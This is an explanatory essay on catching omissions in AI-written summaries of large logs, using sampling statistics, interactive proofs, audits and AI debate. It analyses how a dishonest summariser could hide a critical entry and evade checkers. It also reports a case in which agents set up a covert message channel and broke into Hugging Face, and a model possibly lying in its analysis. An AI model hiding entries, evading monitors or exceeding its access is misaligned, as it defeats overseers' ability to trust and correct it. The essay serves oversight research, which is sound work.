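# Rare omissions in AI summaries of large logs, and what can catch them

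## The log, the summary and the limited checker

A log is a record of events in an organisation's computers, networks and online services. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a log into entries, each with information about one specific event, such as a login or a program crash. Organisations keep logs to investigate break-ins, catch fraud and work out why something stopped running. A large log has millions of entries, and nobody reads it from end to end. Increasingly, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the log and writes a summary. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on LLMs and logs, mentions shift handovers and incident reports as typical uses for these summaries, because reading the raw log is impractical in those situations.

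That saving makes it hard to know whether to trust the summary, because checking it against the full log would mean doing the reading it was meant to avoid. If the AI leaves out the one important entry among millions, a reader who opens a few thousand entries at random will almost certainly miss it.

Suppose a company's access log holds 10 million entries, each recording one action by one user. Salesforce's *Report Event Type*, a documentation page for a widely used customer database, lists what such an entry records when a user runs or exports a report, including the user's ID, the time, the network address, the number of rows and the output format. One entry in the company's log shows an export of customer records that nobody approved. An AI reads the whole log and writes a summary containing the sentence "no unapproved exports". A security officer has to decide whether to accept that sentence,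 but has time to read only 3,000 entries, or 0.03% of the log. At thirty seconds an entry, that takes 25 hours. Reading the full log would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly forty years of full-time work.

### Where the problem arises

Training AI systems raises the same difficulty. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe an LLM being trained to determine which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of its records. The model outputs one bit per law, yes or no. Training requires someone to check whether those bits are right, and the straightforward way is for a human expert to read all the pages. Guan and colleagues consider this unreasonably expensive for a single training label, and training needs a great many labels. The research field that studies how a weak overseer can check the output of a more capable AI is called scalable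 oversight.

In this example, a "no" is harder to check than a "yes". The model can back up a "yes" with a page number, but a "no" is correct only if nothing in the hundreds of pages shows a violation, and a single overlooked memo can make it false. If nobody catches a wrong "no", the training process rewards the model for it.

In the summer of 2026, two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by its agents. The agents had found an unintended way to exchange messages and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators had a store of about 20 million entries, some 1.2 million of which carried the prefix that the agents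 used for messages, and about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model run by some of the agents in the attack, had lied in parts of its analysis.

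### What a check has to achieve

The *summariser* is the untrusted AI that has read the whole log and makes claims about it. The *checker* is the overseer, a person or a weaker program, who can read only a small part of the log. Most of the exact results on this situation come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which the summariser is called the prover and the checker is called the verifier. An *entry* is one record of the log, and the checker reads the log in these units. A *critical entry* is one whose presence makes the summary false or changes what someone should do. The access log has one critical entry, and the security officer doesn't know that it exists or where it is.

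A checker follows some procedure: read the summary, perhaps put questions to the summariser, open some entries, then accept or reject. A good procedure has two properties. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects a false summary with high probability, whatever the summariser does. *Honest acceptance* means that the checker accepts a true summary from an honest summariser with high probability. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, attach a number to each. In the terms of the access log, their two targets are:

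- Soundness: for every false summary and every strategy of the summariser, Pr[the checker accepts] ≤ δ.
- Honest acceptance: for every true summary and an honest summariser, Pr[the checker accepts] ≥ 1 − γ.

With δ = 0.05, any given false summary has at most a one-in-twenty chance of being accepted. Achieving both properties is hard when the checker can read only 3,000 entries. Either is trivial alone, since a checker who rejects everything is perfectly sound and one who accepts everything never rejects an honest summariser.

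The first target must hold for "every strategy". Its probability comes from the checker's own random choices, such as which entries to open, and the summariser doesn't know those choices when it writes the summary. A good track record doesn't give the same guarantee, because a summariser that got 99.9% of past logs right may fail on exactly the logs that contain something worth hiding. Zhang and colleagues make a related point that a program that checks well on average can still have systematic blind spots, and a dishonest prover could aim for them.

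The theory's term for honest acceptance is "completeness". Under the strict definition in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), an honest prover with a true statement must convince the verifier with probability 1. The term is confusing when applied to logs, where "complete" more naturally describes a list with nothing missing.

### Omissions and inventions

A summary can be false either by adding something the log doesn't contain (an *invention*) or by leaving out something the log does contain (an *omission*).

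Medicine can illustrate both inventions and omissions, because doctors now use AI "scribes" that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. A sceptical reader can catch such an invention by looking for the examination in the transcript. But if a scribe drops the patient's allergy to penicillin, the note still reads perfectly well. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, describe the difficulty as the lack of any span of output to inspect, since everything in a summary can have support in the source while a decisive condition or quantity is absent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, note that a reviewer can challenge a wrong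 item on a list because it is there in writing, but has to repeat the original search to find a missing one.

An invention in a summary of the access log might be the sentence "user 4417 exported 900 customer records on 3 March". The checker asks for that entry and either opens it or finds that it doesn't exist, which uses one of its 3,000 reads. The sentence "No unapproved exports" is about all 10 million entries, so there is no particular entry for the checker to ask for.

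A summary can omit entries without saying anything false. If the summariser writes "the log contains these exports" and lists 211 of them without claiming that the list is complete, every word may be true, and the checker has no false statement to reject. To catch omissions, the checker therefore needs the summariser to add a claim such as "there are no others", so that a missing entry makes the summary false.

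Omissions are common even where nobody suspects intent. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (2026), which deals with AI summaries of patient records, also describes omission as the most common failure. Its review of 25 hospital admissions found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, each confirmed by at least one of two clinicians. Chen and colleagues studied answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that a model writes for grading others. In a live deployment with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrongly included answers by about ten to one, though another model did the judging. All these figures concern lapses in fairly short documents. They don't measure how often a model would hide an entry deliberately, but soundness doesn't depend on that rate, because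 it has to hold whether the summariser is careless or scheming.

### Three kinds of claim

How much a single missing entry matters depends on what the summariser has claimed.

Some claims in a summary are *rates*, such as "2% of entries are failed logins". In a log of 10 million entries, that means 200,000 failed logins, and one more or fewer makes no practical difference. For the true rate to be 3%, another 100,000 entries would have to be failed logins, so an error large enough to matter involves many entries. Wijk and colleagues made such a claim when they estimated from a random sample that over 90% of the non-message entries in their data related to agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

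The claim "no unapproved exports" is false if the log contains even one. Zhang and colleagues use a conference schedule to show why such claims are easier to disprove than to confirm. An AI proposes the schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser finds that a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and can immediately reject the claim. Had Lee's sessions been compatible, the organiser would have learned only that those two sessions didn't conflict. The METR investigation also involved a claim of this kind. With the help of an OpenAI researcher, the investigators satisfied themselves that the other 18.8 million entries in the store did not look like intentional communication.

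The remaining kind of claim is *these are all of them*, for example "the log contains 212 exports, and here is the list". If S is the set of exports in the log and L is the summariser's list, the claim is true when L = S. It can be wrong because of inventions (entries in L but not in S) or omissions (entries in S but not in L). The checker can test for inventions by opening the listed entries, all 212 if necessary. Ruling out omissions requires a "there are none" claim about the rest of the log, which has the same weakness as other claims of that kind.

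The usual scores for lists hide this weakness. If a list misses a single export, its recall, the share of S that appears in L, is 211/212 or 99.5%, which is excellent by the standards of most software. But if the missing export is the one that nobody approved, the list has failed at the only thing the security officer wanted from it.

### Two kinds of rule

All these claims depend on a rule for deciding which entries count. A *mechanical rule* can be computed from the entry by a known program. For example, Salesforce provides a database query that finds large exports. It selects entries where the output format is a spreadsheet, a text table or a printable page, the row count exceeds 150,000, and the average row is larger than 1,500 bytes. An export that meets both size thresholds contains more than 225 megabytes of data. Two people who run the query on the same entry will get the same answer.

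A *judgement rule* needs a person, or a model whose workings nobody can inspect, to read the entry and decide. Salesforce says the query is useful because a very large download can be a sign of fraud, as when a salesperson takes all the sales leads before leaving for a competitor. But the row count isn't enough to determine whether a particular download was fraudulent, since it may have been the quarterly backup.

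Whether the rule in the running example can be checked mechanically depends on what counts as approval. If the company requires an approval number for every export and keeps a register of valid numbers, a program can look up the number, provided that the log entry includes it and the program has the register. If approval means that a manager agreed to the purpose of the export, someone has to judge whether the export served that purpose.

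A checker who has the full log and a computer can run a mechanical rule over all 10 million entries, and does not need a summariser for the question that rule answers. Mechanical rules are still of interest when the checker lacks this access. For example, a company may be unwilling to give an outside auditor its complete log.

The theory models a judgement rule as an *oracle*, a black box that gives the checker a yes or a no for any entry it submits but doesn't reveal how the answer was reached. Chen, Kalai and Xi use oracles to represent human judgement and also a large outside database such as the web, and they aim to keep the number of questions the checker asks low. In the formal definition that Guan and colleagues use, an oracle is a fixed function, so the same entry always gets the same answer regardless of what came before, whereas human experts are less consistent.

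### Two idealisations

The simplest version of the problem assumes that the log is complete and fixed before the summariser starts writing, and that anyone who opens an entry reads it correctly. Zhang and colleagues begin with similar assumptions. Their schedule and the records behind it don't change during a review, and any revision starts a new review. They also assume at first that the organiser makes every comparison without error, but they later drop this assumption.

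The log has to be fixed before the checker chooses entries, because the summariser, or whoever stores the log, may be the one that supplies them. If it could still edit the log, it could wait to see which entry the checker wanted and supply a harmless version. The checker can guard against this by keeping a *digest*, a short string of fixed length computed from the entire log. NIST's *hash function* glossary entry likens a digest to a fingerprint. Finding two different logs with the same digest is computationally infeasible, so the checker can detect any later change.

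A digest commits to whatever the log contained when the digest was calculated, including any gaps. In practice, logs have gaps and readers make mistakes, and either problem weakens every guarantee that holds in the ideal case.

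## What a uniform random sample can rule out

The security officer could ignore the summariser and open 3,000 of the 10 million entries at random, each equally likely to be picked. Suppose none of them is an unapproved export. How much this supports the summary depends on how many unapproved exports the log would contain if the summary were false.

### The chance of a catch

Suppose a log has n entries, exactly one of them critical, and the checker opens k different entries at random. The checker misses the critical entry on the first read with probability (n − 1)/n. After a first miss, the probability of missing it on the second read is (n − 2)/(n − 1), and so on up to the last read, where it is (n − k)/(n − k + 1). Multiplying these fractions and cancelling gives a probability of (n − k)/n that the checker never opens the critical entry, so the chance of finding it is k/n. For the officer,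 that is 3,000 in 10 million, or 0.03%.

Suppose a fraction f of the entries are critical. Each read misses with probability about 1 − f, so the chance that k reads find at least one critical entry is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. This slightly understates the true chance because the checker never reads the same entry twice, but the difference is tiny as long as k is a small fraction of the log. With 100 unapproved exports, f is 0.00001 and the chance is about 3%.

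For a 95% chance of a catch, the checker needs to read about k = 3/f entries, since that is where (1 − f)^k falls to 0.05. For a single critical entry, the exact chance of a catch is k/n, so reaching 95% takes 9.5 million reads out of 10 million entries.

| Unapproved exports in the log | Share of the log | Chance that 3,000 reads find one | Reads for a 95% chance | Time at 30 seconds a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
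| 1 | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 9.5 million | 79,000 hours |
| 100 | 0.001% | 3% | 295,000 | 2,460 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 26% | 29,900 | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 100,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 300 | 2.5 hours |

The bottom row shows why random sampling has a good reputation. If 1% of the entries are critical, 300 reads are enough, even for a log a thousand times longer.

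Companies that rent storage can use the same arithmetic to check that the provider still has their files. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed a scheme in which the client asks the provider for proof that it holds randomly chosen blocks of a file. An expanded article, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, 1% of which the provider has corrupted. Checking 460 blocks detects the corruption with a probability above 99%. If only one block is corrupted, the probability of detecting it with a check of the same size is 4.6%.

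Ateniese and colleagues consider two kinds of dishonest provider. The first discards much of the data to sell the same space twice, and spot checks work well against it. The second has lost a little data and hides the loss to protect its reputation. They consider plain spot checks unsatisfactory against the second provider, so they add error-correcting codes to the scheme. A summariser that hides one export out of 10 million entries resembles the second provider.

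The formula also gives the largest number of critical entries that a clean sample leaves plausible. Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends the statistician Hanley's rule that if none of n patients suffered a complication, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − rate)^n = 0.05, which gives the highest rate at which n patients in a row would still have a 5% chance of escaping the complication. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

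For the officer, 3,000 clean reads give an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 10,000 unapproved exports in a log of 10 million entries. The true number may well be zero, since this is a limit and not an estimate. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of them look more frequent than they are. But the officer can't use this sample to confirm the summary's claim of zero unapproved exports, because a log with several thousand could also have produced 3,000 clean reads.

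### Questioning the summariser

The officer might do better by asking the summariser questions, such as how many exports there were in March and which department made the most. The officer could then open a few of the entries behind each answer and follow up on anything odd.

This can't help much. To prove this, take a log C that contains no unapproved exports. For each position i, let D_i be the same log with entry i replaced by an unapproved export. The summary "no unapproved exports" is true of C and false of every D_i. The checker may use any procedure that opens at most q entries and rejects an honest summariser's true summary with probability at most γ.

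1. When the log is D_i, the lying summariser pretends that it is C. It gives every answer that an honest summariser would give about C.
2. Compare a run on C with the honest summariser and a run on D_i with the liar, using the same random choices in both. The checker receives identical messages. It also sees identical entries unless it opens entry i. So if it doesn't open entry i, it reaches the same verdict in both runs.
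3. The probability that the checker rejects the false summary is therefore at most γ plus the probability that it opens entry i in the run on C.
4. The checker opens at most q entries per run, so its probabilities of opening each of the n positions add up to at most q. Their average is at most q/n, and at least one position is no likelier than average.

If the critical entry is in such a position, the checker catches the lie with probability at most q/n + γ. The same bound holds on average if the critical entry is equally likely to be in any position.

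With 3,000 reads and a procedure that never rejects an honest summariser, the officer has at most a 0.03% chance of catching a false summary, which is what blind sampling achieves. Allowing a higher γ doesn't help the officer tell false summaries from true ones, because rejecting one summary in twenty at random rejects about 5% of each. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, the officer needs q/n to be at least 0.9, which means 9 million reads.

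Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Until the checker opens entry i, it has seen nothing that distinguishes D_i from C, so nothing it has seen can guide it to that entry. The liar's answers won't contradict each other either, because they are all true of C, a log that could have existed. Real AI systems do make mistakes, and an inconsistent total might expose one, but soundness also has to cover a summariser that makes none, and this lie takes no more skill than an honest summary of C.

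Asking the liar about smaller and smaller parts of the log almost never leads the officer to the critical entry. The officer asks how many unapproved exports there are in each half of the log, picks a half, asks the same about its two halves, and continues until one entry is left to open. For 10 million entries, this takes 24 rounds. The officer would find the critical entry this way if they could tell which half had the false count. But the liar answers "zero" for both halves every time, so the officer has to pick at random and reaches the critical entry with a probability of about one in 10 million.

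Zhang and colleagues obtain a guarantee even when the checker's questions depend on the dialogue, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a purely random check. In their conference schedule, one random check among J requirements exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/J. Follow-up questions leave this guarantee unchanged. If J is 10 million and the checker draws from all the requirements each time, it needs about 30 million checks to be 95% sure of exposing a single conflict, three times as many as checking every requirement once.

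Police sometimes question suspects separately to see whether their stories match. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser show in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that this doesn't help a verifier catch a single omission. In their proof, the provers claim that a set contains every string of n bits. There are 2^n such strings, and the verifier has time to look up only a few, so there is at least one string that it looks up in fewer than half of its possible runs. If that string is removed from the set and all the provers answer as they did before, the verifier will still accept too often. Questioning the provers separately doesn't expose the omission because their answers still match. The argument assumes that all the provers take part in the lie.

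Interactive proofs may seem to contradict this. A prover can convince a fast verifier that a logical formula is false under every possible assignment of true and false to its variables. That is a "there are none" claim about an astronomical number of cases, and the verifier examines hardly any of them. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* recounts how this surprised the field. In 1986 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an artificial setting in which some claims of this type have no interactive proof, and they conjectured the same for the ordinary setting. In 1989 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan disproved the conjecture.

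The two results are compatible. A verifier checking a formula has the whole formula, which is short, and nobody can change its value for one assignment without changing the formula. Fortnow argues that the successful proofs depend on algebraic structure of this kind. A log has no short formula behind it, so somebody can alter one entry and leave the other 9,999,999 unchanged, which is all the swap requires.

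### Claims about rates

The summariser is much more useful when the claim is a rate, because it would have to misreport many entries to support a wrong rate. Suppose the summary says that 40% of the entries come from automated accounts, and the officer wants to reject that figure if it is off by more than a margin g. The random error of a sample of k entries shrinks only as 1/√k, so an officer working alone must read about 1/g² entries. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 entries for a margin of one percentage point.

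Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, reduce this to about 1/g, or 100, by having the untrusted party do most of the work. They are concerned with companies that make claims about their own AI models, such as how often a model gives harmful answers, and with auditors who can't afford to repeat the whole evaluation. An interactive proof of proximity is an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a small part of the data and has to reject only if the data are far from fitting the claim. The simplest version, applied to the log, goes like this:

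1. The officer picks about 1/g² positions at random and sends them to the summariser.
2. The summariser states, for each position, whether the entry comes from an automated account.
3. The officer checks that the share of "yes" answers is close to 40%.
4. The officer then opens about 1/g of these positions, again at random, and rejects the summary if any of the answers is wrong.

Suppose the true rate is 42%. Of 10,000 random positions, about 4,200 will hold entries from automated accounts. To lower the reported share to 40%, the summariser has to give false answers for about 200 of these before it is told which positions the officer will open. Since 2% of the 10,000 answers are then false, an officer who opens 150 positions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer.

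Formally, the verifier must accept claims that are off by at most ε_c and reject claims that are off by more than ε_f, and g is the difference ε_f − ε_c. Couteau and colleagues use the swap argument to prove that the verifier needs about 1/g reads in any protocol. They start from data on which the honest prover must succeed, flip a random 1.5g fraction of the entries, and let the cheating prover answer as if nothing had changed. The verifier can detect the change only if it reads a flipped entry. They also prove that the verifier and the honest prover together need about 1/g² reads, because with fewer, one person could play both parts and use fewer reads than ordinary sampling needs.

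If a single entry can falsify a claim, the margin g has to be 1/n. Then 1/g equals n, and the officer has to read the entire log. The matching lower bounds assume that 1/g² is at most n, which for this log means a margin of at least 0.03%, or about 3,200 entries. They therefore don't cover a margin of one entry, but the swap proof with one changed entry does.

The summariser's help doesn't make "there are none" claims easier to check, even at wide margins. That help cuts the number of reads from about 1/g² to about 1/g, but Couteau and colleagues point out that a checker working alone already needs only about 1/g reads to test a claimed rate of zero, because a single hit refutes the claim. This gives the table's figure of 300 reads for a 1% share. A prover can't bring the number much lower, because every interactive proof of proximity needs about 1/ε reads to rule out a deviation of size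 ε, apart from degenerate cases, as Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023) note in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*.

The halving game shows the same difference. Couteau and colleagues use a version in which the prover and the verifier may judge the same item differently. They prove that one pass, from the full sample down to a single entry, catches a false total with a probability at least equal to the error as a share of the entries. If a rate is off by two percentage points, each pass has at least a 2% chance of catching it, and 150 passes are enough if the two sides judge every entry alike. If one export is hidden in the whole log, the guaranteed chance is one in 10 million per pass.

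### Penalties and repeated lies

Tax offices audit few people and rely on fines to keep the rest honest. A 0.03% chance of detecting a summariser's lie might likewise be enough if the penalty were severe. Let P be the chance of detection, G what the summariser gains from an undetected lie, and Λ what it loses from a detected one. The expected net gain from lying is (1 − P)G − PΛ, which is positive whenever P is below G/(G + Λ).

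*ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit contractors that train language models for others, applies this to small samples. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 items and one of the 200 is bad, P is 5%, and the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. For the officer's 3,000 reads and a single hidden export, the penalty has to be more than 3,300 times the gain, so a lie worth $10,000 would call for a penalty of over $33 million.

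The calculation in *ReplayAudit* assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty, and that the cheater is indifferent to risk and cheats only once. It's doubtful that a fine of this size could be enforced, and it's unclear what would count as an equivalent loss for an AI system. A penalty harsh enough to deter liars would also unfairly punish careless summarisers, because finding the export doesn't show whether the summariser hid it or overlooked it.

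Deterrence works much better if the same party does many small jobs and always has something to lose. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a system in which strangers' computers run AI models for pay, and each worker has collateral that it forfeits if an audit catches it cheating. A worker can cheat by running a smaller model than the customer paid for, which saves a little electricity. This doesn't pay as long as the audit rate times the chance that an audit recognises the cheating times the collateral exceeds the gain. Suppose cheating saves half the price of a job and a worker's collateral equals the price of 10,000 jobs. If audits never miss, checking one job in 20,000 is enough. New workers have little or no collateral and face frequent audits, so a cheat gains nothing by coming back under a new name.

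Even without a penalty, repeated checks help, because the chance of at least one catch grows with each log. A summariser that hides one export in every log will produce about 3,300 false summaries, on average, before a check of 3,000 entries per log exposes it. At one log a day, that takes nine years. If it hides 100 exports in every log, the first catch comes after about 34 logs, or roughly a month. When each export does little harm, the company may be able to tolerate a month of undetected false summaries, and the first catch gives it a reason to go back over the earlier logs. Sparse checks are therefore enough if the company can bear the harm from one false summary multiplied by the average number produced before the first catch.

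The reader also has to recognise the harm when they open the entry. The essay *low stakes alignment* describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. It argues that AI could still cause a great deal of trouble there if people can't understand the individual pieces. A random sample would include many of these pieces, but a reader who couldn't understand them would pass them all.

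Repeating the check doesn't help with an event that has to happen only once. If a salesperson exports the customer list and takes it to a competitor, the company can't get it back, and catching it nine years later doesn't help. The summariser could deliberately misreport only this log. All the earlier clean checks would be accurate, and the chance of a catch that day would still be 0.03%.

### What the proof takes for granted

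The swap proof covers every procedure that fits its description, so a checker who wants to do better has to change the situation that it describes. It relies on four premises:

- Nobody else points to the entry. Everything the checker hears comes from the liar or its accomplices, who can all describe the clean log. If someone who has read the real log names the position of the unapproved export, the checker needs one read.
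- The checker doesn't know where the critical entry is likely to be. The figure q/n comes from spreading q reads over n equally plausible positions. If the officer has good reason to think that an unapproved export would be among 50,000 entries made by departing staff, 3,000 reads there find it with a probability of 6%, which is 200 times better.
- The checker holds no trusted digest of the log. Before the conversation starts, it knows nothing that would differ between C and D_i. A digest does differ, and the checker can demand that the summariser prove its claims against it, which rules out simply reciting the answers for the clean log.
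- One entry affects only one place. C and D_i agree everywhere except at position i, so nearly every read returns the same thing for both. If the log were stored in a form in which changing one entry altered a large share of the stored symbols, a few random reads could tell the two apart.

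## Pointers to the critical entry, from the summariser or a rival AI

If the access log contains an unapproved export, anyone who knows where it is can prove this to the security officer by giving its entry number. The officer opens entry 7,204,118, sees the export and rejects the summary. It doesn't matter who supplied the pointer or why, because the officer relies on the entry itself.

If a summary falsely says there are no critical entries, a pointer to one lets the officer expose the error by reading that entry, but no such pointer can confirm a true summary because no single entry in the raw log proves that there are none. The officer therefore needs somebody who has found the critical entry and wants to reveal it.

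### What the summariser can point to

The officer can require the summariser to give a position in the log for every positive statement. As with the list of 212 exports, this exposes what the summariser invented but not what it left out.

The officer could also ask the summariser for the 3,000 most suspicious entries, worst first. If the summariser is honest but has poor judgement, these are much more useful to read than a random sample. It may have left an odd export out of the summary as probably approved, but if it still ranks that export 40th, the officer will see it. A dishonest summariser will leave the export off the list, as will an honest one that misclassified it as the quarterly backup. The officer then reads 3,000 harmless entries and may feel reassured without good reason.

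A more demanding request is for the summariser to label every entry, for example as "not an export", "approved export" or "unapproved export". This takes little extra work because the summariser has already read the whole log. Before the officer chooses which entries to open, the summariser gives the officer a digest of all 10 million labels, so it can't change one later. To hide the export, it has to label that entry falsely.

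A random check of k labels still finds one false label with probability k/n, which is 0.03% for 3,000 reads. The swap proof also still applies, because the liar can copy out the labels that would be true of a clean log. Labels make a difference if the export is discovered another way, such as through a customer complaint. The summariser could otherwise say that the entry hadn't seemed worth mentioning, but a false label gives the company a specific false statement to penalise. Labels also make it easier to compare the summariser's reading of the log with someone else's. If another AI labels the same entries and disagrees about 500 of them, the officer can read all 500 in about four hours.

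### Counting by halves

If the summariser gives only a total, the checker can make it commit to the counts behind that total. For example, suppose entries 2, 5 and 6 in a log of eight entries are exports. To hide entry 6, the summariser reports only two exports.

1. The summariser states a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to two. It claims one export in entries 1–4 and one in entries 5–8. The second count should be two.
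2. The checker picks a half at random. If it picks entries 5–8, the summariser claims one export in entries 5–6 and none in entries 7–8.
3. The checker picks again. If it picks entries 5–6, the summariser claims that entry 5 is an export and entry 6 isn't.
4. The checker opens one of these two entries at random. If it opens entry 6, it has caught the lie.

The checker has to make the right choice three times, so the chance of a catch is 1/8, the same as if it had opened one of the eight entries at random.

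The summariser can't lower this chance by moving the lie around. If it claims no exports in entries 1–4 and two in entries 5–8, the false claim ends up at entry 2 and the chance is still 1/8. If it claims two in entries 1–4 and none in entries 5–8, the first count is wrong by one and the second by two, which raises the chance to at least 3/8. Couteau and colleagues prove a lower limit for this game that holds however the summariser spreads the lie. If the checker picks each part with a probability proportional to its size, the current count's error per entry stays the same on average from one level to the next.

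If somebody who knows the true counts tells the checker which half is wrong at each step ("5–8", then "5–6", then "6"), the checker is certain to find the export with one read. In a log of 10 million entries, this takes 24 directions and still only one read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this procedure for counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. One AI states the total and the subtotals, and another says which half is wrong. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime.

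### A rival with something to gain

The company can give the same log to a second AI, the *rival*, and reward it for finding any critical entry that the summary left out. The swap proof assumes that everyone who speaks to the checker takes part in the lie, so it doesn't apply if even one rival is honest. The rival has to search the whole log, so the company pays for two AI readings and saves only human time.

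*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read when two AIs argue for opposite answers. If the judge reads ℓ bits, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ different positions. So if any of n positions could change the right answer, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For the claim "none of these 10 million entries is critical", if each entry is one bit, the judge must read at least 24 bits, which is about what it takes to write down one entry's position.

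Their method needs only about 27 bits. One AI writes out every step of the computation, the other names a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks that step. The result assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power and that the one with the right answer plays perfectly.

### How a debate works

The original proposal by Irving and colleagues is a training method in which two AIs compete for a judge's verdict:

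1. Both AIs receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

In their example, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each side attacks the other's weakest point, rather than a full list of each place's advantages. An AI loses if it changes its answer halfway through, for example to Hawaii.

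The debate proposal depends on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It treats this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. A single hidden entry in a fixed log is a favourable case, because the liar has no defence once the rival names the entry's position. But the judge must be able to trust whatever the AIs reveal, just as, in the proposal's example, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A digest of the log taken beforehand can provide this trust.

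The proposal included one small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of an image. When those pixels were chosen at random from the non-black ones, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided between the two digits, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates.

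These figures aren't quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked alone and between two in the debate. However, the honest player counted as the winner only if it could beat all nine possible lies. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move, and the researchers decided in advance which would be honest. The experiment therefore showed that honesty was usually the winning strategy in this game, but not that training would lead an AI to adopt it.

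The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which supports making a summariser commit to its labels early. Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because players could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing black where the 8 should have a stroke, but the rules did not let it point to something missing.

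### Writing out every step

The 2018 theory assumed that the honest AI could do unlimited computation, which no real system can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; presented at a machine learning conference in 2024) removes this assumption. One AI writes out the whole computation, including every point that calls for human judgement. The other points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that. The honest AI does little more work than the task requires, and it wins even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. After training, people stop judging, and the system accepts the first AI's output unless the other AI objects.

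For the access log, the written computation is a list that labels each entry and gives a reason for each label. The rival objects by pointing to a false label. If everyone agrees on how to judge an entry, reading that one entry is enough to check the claim "no unapproved exports".

It works much less well if human judgements vary. In the version of the protocol for that case, the AI states how likely a human is to say yes at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where the AI excludes a study and states a three-in-four chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If the rival objects, human raters examine the study, and the AI wins if close to three-quarters of them find the flaw.

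The number of ratings this takes grows with the square of a quantity K, which measures how far the final answer can shift when every judgement shifts slightly. For a "there are none" claim, K is about as large as the log. If each of 10 million entries becomes one-billionth more likely to count as critical, the chance that at least one does rises by about 1 percentage point, so K is about 10 million and its square is about 100 trillion. The officer can still confirm a blatant export in one read. But under the theorem, it takes a very large number of ratings to rule out a summariser that understates the risk of every entry by an amount too small to measure.

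### Facts spread over several entries

A pointer works best when one entry is enough to show the problem. Suppose a salesperson knows the security team looks for exports of more than 150,000 rows, and so takes the customer list in six exports of 100,000 rows each, using three colleagues' accounts. Each entry looks harmless on its own, and the label "approved export" may be true of all six. The rival AI then has no false label to dispute, and has to show the officer the six entries together.

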